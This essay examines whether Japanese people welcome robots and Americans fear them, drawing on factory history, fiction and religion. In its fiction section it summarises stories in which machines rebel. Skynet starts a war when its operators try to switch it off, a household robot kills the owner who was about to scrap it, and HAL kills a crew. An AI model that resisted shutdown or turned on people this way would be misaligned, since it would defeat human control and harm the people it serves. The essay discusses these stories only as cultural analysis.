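# Japanese and American attitudes to robots and AI risk

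## The claim that Japan welcomes robots and the United States fears them

Journalists, engineers and scholars have compared Japanese and American attitudes to robots and artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 1980s. The usual claim is that people in Japan welcome robots as helpers and friends, that people in the United States expect robots to turn on their makers, and that religion, fiction and history explain the difference. Writers first made this claim about welding arms in car factories. They later extended it to walking humanoids and robot pets, then AI software, and eventually the question of whether advanced AI could kill everyone.

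Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, made close to the strongest version of the claim in *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* (2018). Ito, who grew up in Japan's robot cartoon culture, wrote that the Japanese "have no fear of our new robot overlords" and are rather looking forward to them. He offered two causes. One is animism, the belief or habit of treating non-human things, including objects, as having a spirit or inner life, which he connected with Japan's Shinto religion. The other is slavery. People who held slaves on an industrial scale feared that the slaves would overthrow them, and Ito wondered whether Westerners now feel the same fear about machines. Japan had something like slavery, he added, but never on that scale. If he is right, American fear of robots has little to do with robots themselves. This version of the claim is strong partly because it explains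 Japanese ease and American unease separately, with causes that predate robots.

### Factories, a cartoonist and a book

The first difference that needed explaining was economic. American engineers built the prototype industrial robot in 1959, and the first one reached Japan in 1967. By 1982 two-thirds of the world's robots were at work in Japan, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Robots in Japan* (1982), an American television programme built around a documentary by the Japanese broadcaster NHK. Joseph Engelberger, one of the American inventors, recalled on the programme that 600 people came to his first meeting in Japan, when he could hardly interest anyone in the United States.

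One reason American reporters gave for Japan's acceptance of robots was spiritual. On 10 January 1982 the New York Times published "Japan's Love Affair with the Robot" by Henry Scott Stokes, who had spoken to Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created the boy robot Astro Boy. *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist Inspired Concept of "The Uncanny Valley"* (Borody, 2013) quotes Tezuka's remarks at length. Tezuka said that the Japanese, unlike "Christian Occidentals", do not set man apart from the world about him, and so "we accept robots easily along with the wide world about us". He also said that robots meet no resistance in Japan.

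Writers have repeated Tezuka's remark ever since, sometimes changing it. Ito left out the opening words about Christians. Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) presented the remark as a description of how Japan sees AI, although Tezuka had not mentioned AI. Tezuka, a cartoonist whose most famous character was a robot, was giving his own opinion of his compatriots.

Stokes also quoted a Tokyo psychologist, Seiichiro Akiyama, who said that Japanese people give robots names and respond to them almost as human beings. Ten months later The MacNeil/Lehrer Report quoted an unnamed Japanese psychologist in nearly the same words and traced the attitude to Buddhist values. Before that, however, the programme gave a practical explanation. Japan was short of some 800,000 skilled workers, robots did the unpleasant and dangerous jobs, and the man who used to do them often became the robots'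 supervisor. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ask a robot to show you around Japan's Expo '85* (1982) also described the Japanese as less suspicious of robots than Westerners. It pointed to low unemployment and to the fact that robots arrived while companies had frozen hiring after the 1973 oil crisis, so they relieved overworked staff. Engelberger blamed managers for the slow American uptake and rejected the common view that American workers were the obstacle.

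Not everyone in Japan was at ease, either. Four days after Stokes's article, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan debates robot promise of a 'brave new world'* (1982) reported that Japanese labour federations were worried about automation's effect on lifetime employment. Tetsuo Ihara, a professor in Tokyo, wanted a tax on each robot to pay for the insurance and pensions of the workers it replaced. Robert MacNeil closed his broadcast with a Japanese business magazine's poll in which 97% of in-house unions and 79% of management expected robots to increase unemployment. He gave neither the sample size nor the wording, so the percentages deserve little weight. Still, it seems a Japanese worker could get along well with the robot on the line while expecting it to eliminate jobs.

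The first book on the subject for American readers was Frederik Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988). According to Katayama's *Meet the Man Who Predicted Japan's Humanoid Robot Craze*, Schodt was an American interpreter who often worked for Tezuka and had lived in Japan as a child. Around the end of 1984 he toured factories in the United States, saw very few robots, and decided that the explanation had to lie beyond the machines themselves. He interviewed people in both countries and read Japan's daily industrial newspapers. The book has chapters on cartoon robots, toy robots, factory robots and religion. The paperback's cover carried the question "Why are Japanese so comfortable around robots?", which takes the comfort for granted.

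Schodt was more careful in the book itself. Krebs (2006), in *On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots in Japanese Mangas*, used it to explain why the Japanese accepted robots. He cited 36 pages of it on lifetime employment, cooperative unions, good schooling and full employment, and three on Shinto and a favourable attitude to technology. Schodt also warned readers against the impression that the Japanese had "some sort of cosmic connection with industrial robots". *Machine Faith* (2025), a study of giant-robot cartoons, repeats this warning. Schodt found that factories had mostly stopped naming their robots once they owned too many to name. Gensuke Okada, who had helped to bring robots to the manufacturer Kawasaki, told him that Japanese companies wanted the work done faster and better, and that religion had nothing to do with it.

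Later accounts left out much of this. The American roboticist Hans Moravec, reviewing *Inside the Robot Kingdom* for American Scientist, suggested two causes for Japan's embrace of robots: the country had skipped the terrible early stages of the industrial revolution, and its main religions attributed souls to things. He did not mention lifetime employment or the unions. Schodt's book sold badly, so it probably owed its influence to the people who wrote about Japan afterwards. MIT Technology Review's *Japan's Friendly Robots* (1999) quoted Schodt on Astro Boy and described the intelligent robot in Western culture as a slave who will sooner or later challenge its masters.

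Many people in Japan made the same claim about themselves. The science journalist Takashi Tachibana, whom Krebs quotes, credited Astro Boy with making Japan one of the most robot-friendly nations in the world. A popular Japanese book of 2006, *Robots Will Save Japan*, said that the Japanese have a special feeling for robots. According to the anthropologist Hirofumi Katsuno, whose view *Machine Faith* reports, officials and companies that want Japan to lead in robotics gain from presenting humanoid robots as an authentic national tradition. The claim may still be true, but the number of people who repeat it, in either country, is poor evidence for it.

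### From robots to rogue AI

A robot, in the ordinary sense, is a machine with a body that carries out physical tasks with some independence. This definition is loose. In the 1982 broadcast, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, credited Japan with nearly 6,000 robots, while the narrator put the number at more than 76,700 and remarked that countries define the word differently. AI software is a program that does things people would otherwise need intelligence for, such as translating, writing or planning. It can work without a robot, as a chatbot does, and some robots use hardly any AI, such as a welding arm that repeats one movement all day.

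The difference matters a great deal for the version of the claim that Bill Benzon, an American writer on culture, raised in *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?* (2022). A rogue AI is a system that acts against its makers' intentions and escapes their control. Benzon had asked on Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose readers often discuss such dangers, whether anyone knew how people in Japan currently felt about the possibility that rogue AI threatened human existence. The rest of his post's title gives his own answer, "As far as I can tell, not the Japanese." He had no survey and relied on Schodt's book, Ito's essay and his own reading of Astro Boy, all of which are about robots. He acknowledged the gap, writing that attitudes to robots are not "quite the same thing, but very close".

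It is unclear how closely attitudes to robots are related to attitudes to AI risk, and much of the comparison between the two countries depends on this. AI risk is the possibility that AI causes serious harm, including lost jobs, criminal misuse and loss of human control. Existential risk from AI is the much narrower possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Benzon was asking about existential risk, and he set aside the fear of losing jobs because he thought it existed everywhere. But the friendly factory robots of 1982 are relevant mainly to jobs and daily companionship, since no one could have suspected them of planning a takeover.

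Benzon printed at length a reply from a pseudonymous commenter, Erusian, who warned that it was speculation. Erusian suggested that Europeans imagined artificial people long before they could build them, and so had time to become afraid of them. East Asians, in this account, feared the Europeans who arrived with better weapons, and saw machines as the way to fight back. Erusian also reported encountering fear of an AI takeover almost nowhere outside the United States, and within it only in a few subcultures, mostly around northern California. If this is right, those subcultures are the unusual case rather than Japan, and Shinto would not help explain why people in Ohio or Portugal are also unafraid.

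Later writers have mostly ignored the difference between robots and AI. *Techno animism versus Replacement Theory* (2023), an essay on Japan and the United States, treats attitudes to AI, automation and robotics as one thing and illustrates them with film robots and Tezuka's remark. The Japan Times (2025) contrasted a "Terminator" school of thought about AI risk, in which robot overlords kill everyone, with a Japanese researcher's case for AI systems as valued colleagues. But someone could believe both that an AI system could kill people and that people should treat it as a colleague, because the first belief is about what the system is able and inclined to do and the second is about how to live with it.

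A woman who owns an Aibo, Sony's robot dog, might pat it when she comes home and be sad when it goes away for repair. She might also have read that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do their own engineers' work, and worry that nobody will be able to stop such a system if its goals turn out to be wrong. These attitudes are consistent, since the dog does tricks in her living room and she can switch it off. Researchers would class her as at ease with machines if they asked only about robots, and as frightened if they asked only about human extinction.

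### Four claims and a cause

The popular claim therefore contains at least four separate ones, and any of them could be true without the others:

- People in Japan like robots more than people in the United States do.
- They trust AI more.
- They expect more good from it.
- They fear an AI catastrophe less.

Psychologists study liking in two ways. They can ask people how they feel about robots, which measures an explicit attitude, or they can time people as they sort words and pictures, and infer an implicit attitude from their speed. Someone who associates robots with pleasant things should sort faster when pictures of robots and pleasant words are assigned to the same key. The timed method is useful here because people in Japan have heard for forty years that the Japanese love robots, and some may give the answer they think is expected of them. Americans who grew up with *The Terminator*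 could overstate their dislike for the same reason.

Trust is a willingness to rely on something that could let you down. Pollsters ask people about it directly. Researchers can also have people play games for money with a machine and see whether they cooperate with it or exploit it. Games have the advantage of recording what people do, but the sums are small, and a player may treat a machine well for reasons other than trust.

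The main evidence on expected benefits is again polls, along with government plans, which show what officials hope robots will do, and the experience of nursing homes that have tried them. The number of robots in a country's factories is a much worse guide, even though the discussion started there, because factory managers buy those robots and may do so because they cannot find welders.

Fear of catastrophe is the hardest of the four to measure. Polls on extinction can miss the difference between people who have considered the case for existential risk and rejected it and people who have never heard of it, because neither group worries about AI. The published arguments of AI researchers in both countries therefore matter as well. People who fear AI can also have high hopes for it. Ito observed that many of the powerful Westerners who warn about machines ruling over humans are also racing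 to build them.

The claim that culture causes these differences rests on the other four. It needs more evidence than a difference in the polls, because the two countries also differ in the age of their populations, their labour markets, and what their governments and companies say about robots. One way to test it is to look at other countries. *Techno animism versus Replacement Theory* notes that Germany, which has a Christian majority, comes close behind Singapore, Japan and South Korea in its use of robots, and concludes that Christianity alone cannot be what makes Americans wary. It then attributes the wariness to Christianity combined with the history of American slavery, an explanation that fits hardly any country except the United States and is therefore very difficult to test. Another way is to look at change over time. If Japanese workers accepted robots because their jobs were safe,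 acceptance should fall when jobs are in danger, whereas acceptance based on a centuries-old view of nature should hold up much better.

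## Robots in Japanese and American fiction

Fiction is the usual evidence that Japanese and American attitudes to robots differ. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI's effects on society, makes the standard comparison: violent films such as *The Terminator* have led Americans to picture killer robots, while the Japanese may be more likely to think of the much-loved Astro Boy and so may hesitate less about living with machines. The roboticist Heather Knight drew a similar contrast in a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to Stimson (2014) in Anime News Network, Knight described Japanese robots as "cute and cuddly" and American ones as "scary", and gave *The Terminator* and *RoboCop* as examples. *RoboCop* is an odd choice, since its hero, a murdered policeman rebuilt by a company as a cyborg, spends much of the film protecting people.

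The argument holds only if Japanese and American stories about machines differ and those stories affect how people feel about real machines. Anyone can check the first claim by reading and watching the stories, but the second requires evidence about audiences, which is much scarcer.

### Why the machines rebel

The Western stories of rebellion begin outside the United States. In Mary Shelley's English novel *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature from parts of dead bodies and runs away in disgust. Almost everyone else who sees the creature is horrified too. It asks Victor to make it a companion. He begins the work but destroys the unfinished companion, and the creature takes revenge by killing his friend and his bride.

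The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in Prague in 1921. Sun's *How the Image of “Robot” Changed in Japanese Modernism Period* describes Čapek's robots as soft bodies with internal organs, which a factory makes from an artificial living substance to do work. A woman named Helena wants to show the world that they are people's equals. In a scene reprinted in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, a robot named Radius tells her, "I don't want any master. I want to be master over others." He later leads a revolt. Helena, hoping to end the danger, has burned the only instructions for making robots, which leaves the people in the factory with nothing to bargain with, as the technology magazine New Atlas explains. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a clerk, whom they spare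 because he works with his hands. Humanity was already dying out because people had stopped having children.

In the best-known American films, the machines' motive for attacking people changed from revenge for mistreatment to removing a threat. In *The Terminator* (1984), the United States hands its defences to a computer network called Skynet, which decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet attacks after it becomes self-aware and its frightened operators try to switch it off.

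On its own, *The Matrix* (1999) seems to follow the same pattern. Machines have won a war against humanity and keep people unconscious as a source of power, while feeding them a simulated world. *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of animated films that fill in the background, gives the war a cause much closer to Čapek's. A household robot kills the owner who was about to scrap it, people massacre robots in response, and the surviving robots set up their own state, which people then attack. The Wachowskis, the American directors of *The Matrix*, wrote this history, and a Japanese director and studio animated it, so it is hard to assign to either country's tradition.

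In most of these stories, people mistreat the machine first. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, read the robots of *R.U.R.* as a reflection of racial discrimination and slave labour. In *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, Higbie traces how the robot changed for American audiences from a figure in a play about workers' revolution in the early 1920s to a symbol of technological unemployment by the 1930s. Americans who disliked robots at that time may have been worried about their wages.

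### *R.U.R.* in Tokyo

*R.U.R.*, the archetypal story of a robot rebellion, reached Japan at almost the same time as America and is nearly as much a part of Japan's tradition as of America's. A translation appeared in 1923 and set off a boom in robot stories, according to Red Circle Authors' *Factbook*, and the Tsukiji Little Theatre in Tokyo staged the play in 1924. That year Shirō Kunieda published "Human Manufacturing", which *A Study on the Acceptance of ‘Artificial man-Robot’ in the 1920s* traces to Čapek's influence.

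Sun compared what magazines in the two countries went on to write. In 1925 a contributor to the Japanese popular science magazine *Kagaku Gahō* warned that manufacturing people for economic ends would eventually lead to ruin. In October 1927 the American company Westinghouse announced Televox, a box that operated switches in response to sounds sent over a telephone line. The New York Times illustrated the news with a cartoon of a jointed figure with arms and legs, and the press in both countries gradually came to depict robots as metal rather than flesh.

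In 1928, the American magazine *Popular Science Monthly* told readers that they need not fear scientific robots would revolt as Čapek had imagined, and it credited the machines' designers for them. The Japanese magazine *King* made more extravagant claims in 1929, describing the robot Televox playing cards, directing traffic, shaving customers and going to church on Sundays. Sun concludes that the Japanese saw robots as equal or superior to people, while Americans saw them as tools. A handful of articles is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and Sun acknowledges that *King* may simply have been trying to attract readers. The articles also fit poorly with the popular claim that Americans fear robots more than the Japanese do, since it was the American magazine that told readers not to worry.

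The Japanese biologist Makoto Nishimura, who had studied at Columbia University and wrote for an Osaka newspaper, answered *R.U.R.* by building an automaton. He called it Gakutensoku, "learning from the laws of nature", and showed it at a Kyoto exposition in 1928. In *Japan's First Robot*, Satō describes a figure about three metres high, sitting at a desk with a pen in one hand and a lamp in the other. Air pumped through rubber tubes moved its eyes, cheeks, mouth and chest. It closed its eyes as if to meditate, opened them, lit the lamp and smiled as it wrote. Nishimura gave it a crown of leaves and a face that combined features of people from all over the world, as a symbol of racial equality. In 1931 he complained that Western robots were built around work, and said "artificial slaves" would be a better name for them.

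Frumer (2020) recounts in *The short, strange life of the first friendly robot* that Gakutensoku toured Asia before it mysteriously disappeared, while Satō says it was lost on a tour of Germany. Satō sees in it the beginnings of a Japanese tendency to make robots friendly, but Sun traces Nishimura's wish to find art in a machine to the European avant-garde, above all the Italian Futurists, who admired speed and engines, and the Russian Constructivists, who made art out of industrial materials.

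Other Japanese writers of the time found machines terrifying. After Fritz Lang's German film *Metropolis* reached Japan in 1929, left-wing authors wrote many stories in which machines brutally kill factory workers, according to *Horror and Machines in Prewar Japan* (Nakamura, 2002). Writers of detective fiction borrowed the imagery. One of them, Kyūsaku Yumeno, wrote of a narrator who watches a factory wake up by itself and wonders how many bodies its machines have torn apart. His novel *Dogura magura* (1935) contains no robots, but its hero, a patient in a mental hospital, gradually discovers that his own mind runs like a mechanism that others can set off. Yumeno blamed Western science for destroying what was sacred in Japanese culture. His case shows that a strong attachment to Japanese tradition could also lead a writer to hate machines.

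In *No Place for Robots*, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson acknowledges the evil robots in Japanese science fiction but judges that the dominant view of robots in Japan has been very positive since the 1920s. She may well be right, but nobody polled Japanese readers in 1929, so the judgement depends on which books and magazines a scholar emphasises.

### Astro Boy and Doraemon

According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), the cartoons *Astro Boy* (1952) and *Doraemon* (1969) have significantly affected how the Japanese see AI and robots.

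*Astro Boy* begins much as *Frankenstein* does. Dr Tenma, a senior government scientist, loses his son in a car accident and builds a robot that looks like the boy. When he realises the robot will never grow up, he turns against it and sells it to a circus, where robots fight each other for a crowd. A kinder scientist, Professor Ochanomizu, rescues the robot and gives it a home. Like Shelley's creature, Astro Boy has been rejected by his maker, but he takes no revenge. He uses his strength to defend people, many of whom despise robots.

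That contempt drives many of the plots. Robots in the series can think and suffer, but the law binds them to serve human beings, and people beat them, scrap them and campaign against their rights. In "The Blue Knight", a Tezuka story from the mid-1960s, this treatment leads to an uprising. A robot takes up arms against people who mistreat robots and founds a robot nation. Astro Boy, the most famous friendly robot in Japan, tries to keep the peace but eventually joins the uprising. Tezuka's remark that the Japanese accept robots easily is hard to reconcile with the society he drew.

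*Doraemon* is much gentler. A robot cat comes back from the 22nd century to help Nobita, a lazy and unlucky schoolboy, and lives with his family. In a typical episode, Nobita begs for a gadget from the future, uses it to show off or avoid his homework, and suffers when this backfires. The gadgets usually work as intended, and the trouble comes from how Nobita uses them. But in the 1986 film *Nobita and the Steel Troops*, an army of robots arrives from another planet to capture humans as slaves.

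Both cartoons put a robot in a child's home, which is probably a real difference from Skynet. But this compares family cartoons with an adult thriller. A fairer test would compare Japanese and American disaster stories, and separately compare the two countries' stories about robot companions.

### What ends the world

Japan has produced a great many apocalyptic narratives, meaning stories in which the present world ends in a catastrophe, often followed by a new order. Usually something other than a robot is responsible:

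- In *Godzilla* (1954), American hydrogen bomb tests disturb a prehistoric monster, which destroys Tokyo. A scientist kills it with a weapon of his own and dies with it, so that nobody can make him build another.
- In Sakyō Komatsu's novel *Virus* (1964), a germ weapon escapes and kills nearly everyone. Automatic missile systems then fire at countries with hardly anybody left in them.
- In Komatsu's *Japan Sinks* (1973), movements in the earth's crust drag the whole country under the sea.
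- In *Akira*, a comic of the 1980s that became a film in 1988, a secret government programme gives children psychic powers that it cannot control, and one of them wrecks the city.
- In *Neon Genesis Evangelion* (1995–96), a hidden committee plans to dissolve all individual people into a single being, and uses teenage pilots in giant living machines to bring this about.

Weapons, nature and human ambition cause the catastrophes. Komatsu's missiles come closest to a catastrophe caused by machines, but they only carry out an order that their makers forgot to cancel.

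Literary scholars have mostly explained these stories through history. In a 1993 article on Japanese disaster fiction, Susan Napier contrasted *Godzilla*, in which scientists and officials work together to defeat the monster, with *Akira*, which presents the collapse of authority almost with delight. Motoko Tanaka's 2014 book on apocalypse in Japanese science fiction connected the postwar stories with defeat, the atomic bombs and Japan's unequal relationship with the United States. She found that in many works since the 1990s, the end of the world has become the setting for a young hero's private troubles. If Napier and Tanaka are right, Japanese writers had less need to use robots to represent destruction because American bombers had already destroyed their country's cities.

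But Tezuka again wrote a clear exception. In the "Future" volume of *Phoenix* (1967–68), the last human beings live in a few underground cities in the 35th century and let supercomputers govern them. The computers of two cities reach opposite conclusions, neither can accept that it has miscalculated, and they go to war and wipe out humanity. Unlike Skynet in *The Terminator*, which came out 16 years later, these computers do not want to get rid of people. The war happens because people have stopped making decisions for themselves, which is arguably closer to some present-day worries about AI than an attack by armed robots is.

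American fiction also has many catastrophes without rogue machines, such as nuclear war, plagues and asteroids. Still, some of the most famous American stories about the end of humanity involve machines with aims of their own, and it is difficult to name a Japanese story of that kind as widely known as *The Terminator*. This difference concerns fear of an AI catastrophe and has little bearing on whether people would like a robot in the house.

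### Friendly American machines

Isaac Asimov, an American writer born in Russia, was tired of stories about robots rebelling long before *The Terminator*. Osawa and colleagues write that he was concerned about the habit of treating artificial beings as monsters, and introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in response. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey people unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Most of the stories in *I, Robot* (1950) are about behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the laws alone. Readers could easily come away liking robots but doubting that any set of rules will control them.

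Screen robots are often easier to love. R2-D2, the small barrel-shaped robot of *Star Wars* (1977), repeatedly saves the human heroes. In *Short Circuit* (1986), which *Techno animism versus Replacement Theory* mentions as an exception to the American pattern, a military robot comes to life and refuses to be a weapon. Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94), wants to become more human. In a 1989 episode, a hearing considers whether he is his employer's property, and he wins the right to choose for himself. The episode gave American viewers their own story of discrimination against a gentle robot, on one of the most popular science fiction programmes of the period.

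The hero of Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) is a rubbish-collecting robot who falls in love. The villain is a spaceship's autopilot, which locks up the captain so that the passengers can never return to Earth. It does this out of excessive obedience to an order that a human executive gave centuries earlier.

### A count of fictional machines

Lists like these prove little, because the person making them chooses what goes in. A systematic count would be better, and Osawa and colleagues came close to one. They asked seven members of Japan's association of science fiction writers (six critics and a novelist) to help choose notable AI systems in fiction. The final list had 115 systems, of which 55 first appeared in Japan and 52 in the United States. The works dated from 1912 to 2019, and 93 of them were novels. Experts then scored each system on features such as consciousness, language, human shape and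 friendliness to people, on a five-step scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers used a statistical method that groups similar items together, and it sorted the machines into four types:

| Type | Number | Examples | Average friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (looks and acts like a person) | 46 | Astro Boy, Asimov's robots | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure (a networked system) | 25 | Skynet, Lacia in *Beatless* | 0.82 |
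| Machine (unintelligent, does one task) | 18 | The robot in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 |
| Buddy (a thinking vehicle or tool) | 26 | HAL 9000, the fighter plane Yukikaze | 0.56 |

The differences in friendliness were not statistically significant. Fictional AIs are on average fairly friendly, even in the group that contains Skynet. HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is classed as a "buddy", so the names of the types are only rough descriptions.

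Osawa and colleagues recorded the country and friendliness of every machine but did not report whether the Japanese ones were friendlier. Other researchers could easily calculate this, since the data are available on reasonable request. However, the result would describe the works that Japanese experts consider important, and those experts were looking for influential and unusual machines. A Japanese critic might know dozens of minor Japanese robots but only the American ones famous enough to reach Japan. Osawa and colleagues warn that their results may reflect a Japanese cultural background.

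### From stories to attitudes

Even if Japanese and American stories about robots differ, they can explain a difference in attitudes only if people in the two countries see different stories, remember different robots from them, and are influenced by those robots in what they expect of real ones.

Japanese and American audiences share more fiction than the argument assumes. *Astro Boy* was on American television from 1963, and *Terminator 2* was a hit in Japanese cinemas. Osawa and colleagues note that American science fiction strongly influences every country, including Japan. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* (2023) covers how different cultures picture intelligent machines, and its publisher likewise describes Hollywood's stories as dominant in the English-speaking West "and beyond". To test this step of the argument, researchers would have to ask comparable people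 in both countries what they had watched and read.

In the same book, the chapter on the United States is about how America imagines AI, while the chapter on Japan, by Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, is about engineers who try to build robots with "heart". Katsuno and White treat that aim as partly political. Someone in Japan who pictures a friendly robot may therefore have got the idea from a company's publicity as easily as from a comic.

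At least one study has directly tested how memories of film robots relate to expectations of real ones, though only in the United States. Green, in *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, reports that researchers at Penn State University asked 379 adults aged 60 to 86 to list up to three films with robot characters, then asked how they felt about those robots. Of the participants, 160 named one film, 129 named two and 90 named three. *The Terminator*, *Star Wars* and *Bicentennial Man* were among the films named most often. Participants who were more familiar with film robots tended to fear robots less.

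This finding counts against blaming Hollywood for American unease, but it is not decisive, because people who already like robots may watch more films about them and remember them better. Every participant also named at least one film, so the study had no comparison group of people who remembered none. An experiment could test whether films change attitudes by showing different films to randomly chosen people and measuring their attitudes before and after, preferably with another measurement months later. A survey comparing Sweden and Japan tested the influence of both popular culture and religion.

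Audiences may also shape the stories. Nakamura points out that prewar Japan had a large market for the bizarre, which affected popular writers' decision to portray machines as a nightmare. Studios and publishers still make what they think will sell. If Japanese children already liked robots, publishers would have had good reason to print more *Doraemon*.

The main objection, however, is that the usual argument relies on selective examples. Someone could cite only *Phoenix*, *The Steel Troops* and Yumeno's murderous factory, along with R2-D2, Data and WALL-E, to argue just as confidently that the Japanese fear machines and Americans adore them. Defenders of the usual argument can reasonably reply that famous stories matter more, since obscure ones influence hardly anyone. But *Star Wars* is at least as famous as *The Terminator*, and the Americans in the Penn State study remembered both.

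## The religious explanation: Shinto, Buddhism and Christian ideas of the end of the world

If Japanese publishers printed friendly robots because their readers already liked them, the liking must have come from somewhere else. Writers who look for an older cause usually choose religion. Their argument has four premises:

- Shinto and Buddhism draw no sharp line between people and things, whereas Christianity does.
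- People in both countries still think in these ways, even if they are not religious.
- People who draw no such line feel more at ease with robots.
- Christianity gives Americans a story of final catastrophe and salvation, which they carry over to AI, and the Japanese have no equivalent.

Christian ideas about the end of the world matter for explaining the fear of an AI catastrophe, but they aren't needed to explain why the Japanese like robots. The belief that objects such as teapots have spirits has little bearing on the fear of catastrophe.

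### Spirits in things

Many later writers rely on Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion. Geraci (2006), in *Spiritual robots*, attributed the Japanese enjoyment of robots partly to Shinto, Japan's indigenous religious tradition, in which kami (spirits or sacred powers) fill the world. Kami can inhabit mountains and trees and, according to Geraci (2010) in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, objects that people have made. Schodt wrote, in a passage that New Savanna (2022) reprints, that samurai swords and carpenter's tools have "souls" in this tradition. Green Shinto notes that people in Japan also hold rites for used needles, dolls and old shoes. By the same reasoning, a robot that has worked beside someone for years might deserve a farewell rite.

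The Buddhist version comes from Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist. In *The Buddha in the Robot*, which appeared in English in 1981, he wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them", meaning the potential to become a buddha. Geraci warns against reading too much into this, because Mori thought that everything has the Buddha-nature and denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. In 1970 Mori also proposed the "uncanny valley", the idea that people will find a robot eerie if it looks almost but not quite human. So a sense of religious kinship with robots evidently doesn't have to make people comfortable around them.

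Kodaiji, a temple in Kyoto, has put the Buddhist idea into practice with a sermon-giving robot in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. The temple's chief steward, Tensho Goto, sees no sacrilege in this. According to AI and Faith, he says that Buddhism means following the Buddha's path, and that a machine, scrap metal or a tree can represent it equally well. Worshippers may be less accepting. Joshua Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues compared people who had heard robots preach with people who had heard human preachers, at a Buddhist temple and a Taoist one. Those who had heard robots found the preachers less credible and showed weaker religious commitment.

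Shinto ceremonies for robots are weaker evidence than they seem that Japanese people believe robots have souls. In the early years of industrial robots, priests performed rites when factories installed them, and workers brought flowers. But people in Japan also take new cars to shrines, chiefly to ask for protection from accidents. Catholic clergy bless the fishing fleet in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and people don't take this as a sign that New England Catholics believe boats have souls.

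The Christian part of the argument starts with Genesis, in which God makes humans in his own image and gives them rule over other creatures. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, add the medieval "great chain of being", which ranked everything from rocks up through plants, animals, people and angels to God. A thinking machine does not fit its assigned place near the bottom. On this view, an engineer who builds one is either claiming God's role or suggesting that people are only machines.

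According to his MIT Media Lab essay, Ito first heard the contrast in the late 1980s, when a Japanese professor told a Honda Foundation meeting that Shinto had helped Japan integrate robots into society. Ito calls Shinto Japan's official national religion, but it lost that status in 1945. He wants Westerners to ask whether being human gives them the right to exploit animals, tools or robots. That is a reasonable question, but Ito is recommending one tradition over another, which gives him a motive to exaggerate the differences between them.

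Christians have found ways to accommodate robots. In the 1990s the theologian Anne Foerst wrote about the image of God and Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She was looking for an answer to the worry that such machines make people less special. In 2017 a German Protestant church introduced BlessU-2, a robot that read out blessings in several languages. Yam and colleagues note that the idea has not spread.

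Frédéric Kaplan, a French researcher who worked at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, proposed a version of the argument that does not depend on God. Sabanovic (2014) lists him beside Geraci among the scholars who use culture to explain Japan's robots. In a 2004 article, Kaplan argued that Westerners use machines to work out what a human being is. They compare the heart to a pump or the mind to a computer, and then define humanity by whatever machines cannot do. Each new machine threatens to shrink what is left, so it both fascinates and frightens them. He thought people in Japan have not defined themselves in this way, so a clever machine does not threaten their idea of what they are. This account is attractive partly because it covers atheists. It also implies that a chatbot that writes poetry should disturb Americans more than a welding arm does, which researchers could check.

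### Salvation by machine

Geraci's other argument is about the United States. Geraci (2010), in *Apocalyptic AI*, traced popular American books about intelligent machines to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He meant above all the books of Moravec, the roboticist who had reviewed Schodt, and of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both predict that machines will soon far exceed human intelligence and that people will copy their minds into computers, which enthusiasts call "uploading". The parallels are close:

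| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the present | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people slow, forgetful and mortal |
| What ends it | God, soon, according to a plan | Technological evolution, soon and inevitably |
| What replaces it | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world, and eventually a thinking universe |
| What happens to people | They receive glorified bodies and live forever | They become software and live forever |
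| What happens to the dead | God raises them | Computers recreate their personalities |

Kurzweil and most of the others reject the Christian God, so Geraci claims that they absorbed the pattern from a Christian culture. He shows that the pattern is there, but it is harder to show where they got it, since people who dislike death could come up with a promise of eternal life on their own.

He also tried to find out how far the ideas had spread. In a survey he advertised on robotics websites, 30% of hobbyists had read at least one of these books. But at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many roboticists told Geraci that they had never discussed such claims. Most contributors to a 2008 special report on the subject in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought the great change was far off or impossible.

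This ending is a happy one, which is a problem for the popular claim about American fear. Moravec and Kurzweil look forward to the arrival of superhuman machines. If Christian tradition shaped their expectations, it made at least some Americans more hopeful about AI than almost anyone in Japan. Geraci offers an answer in an interview, TheoFantastique's *Robert Geraci*. He borrowed from the German theologian Rudolf Otto the idea that people find the holy both terrifying and attractive, and said that science fiction's robots and computers often inspire the same two feelings. This may well be true, but we can't use an explanation that covers both terror and attraction to predict which country will be more afraid. At most, it could explain why both hopeful and fearful Americans expect AI to change everything, while people in Japan expect more limited changes, such as to office work.

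Predictions about the dangers of AI could have religious roots and still be true. Someone may fear losing control of AI because she grew up with the Book of Revelation or because she has read about how AI systems behave in tests, but whether she is right depends on the systems themselves.

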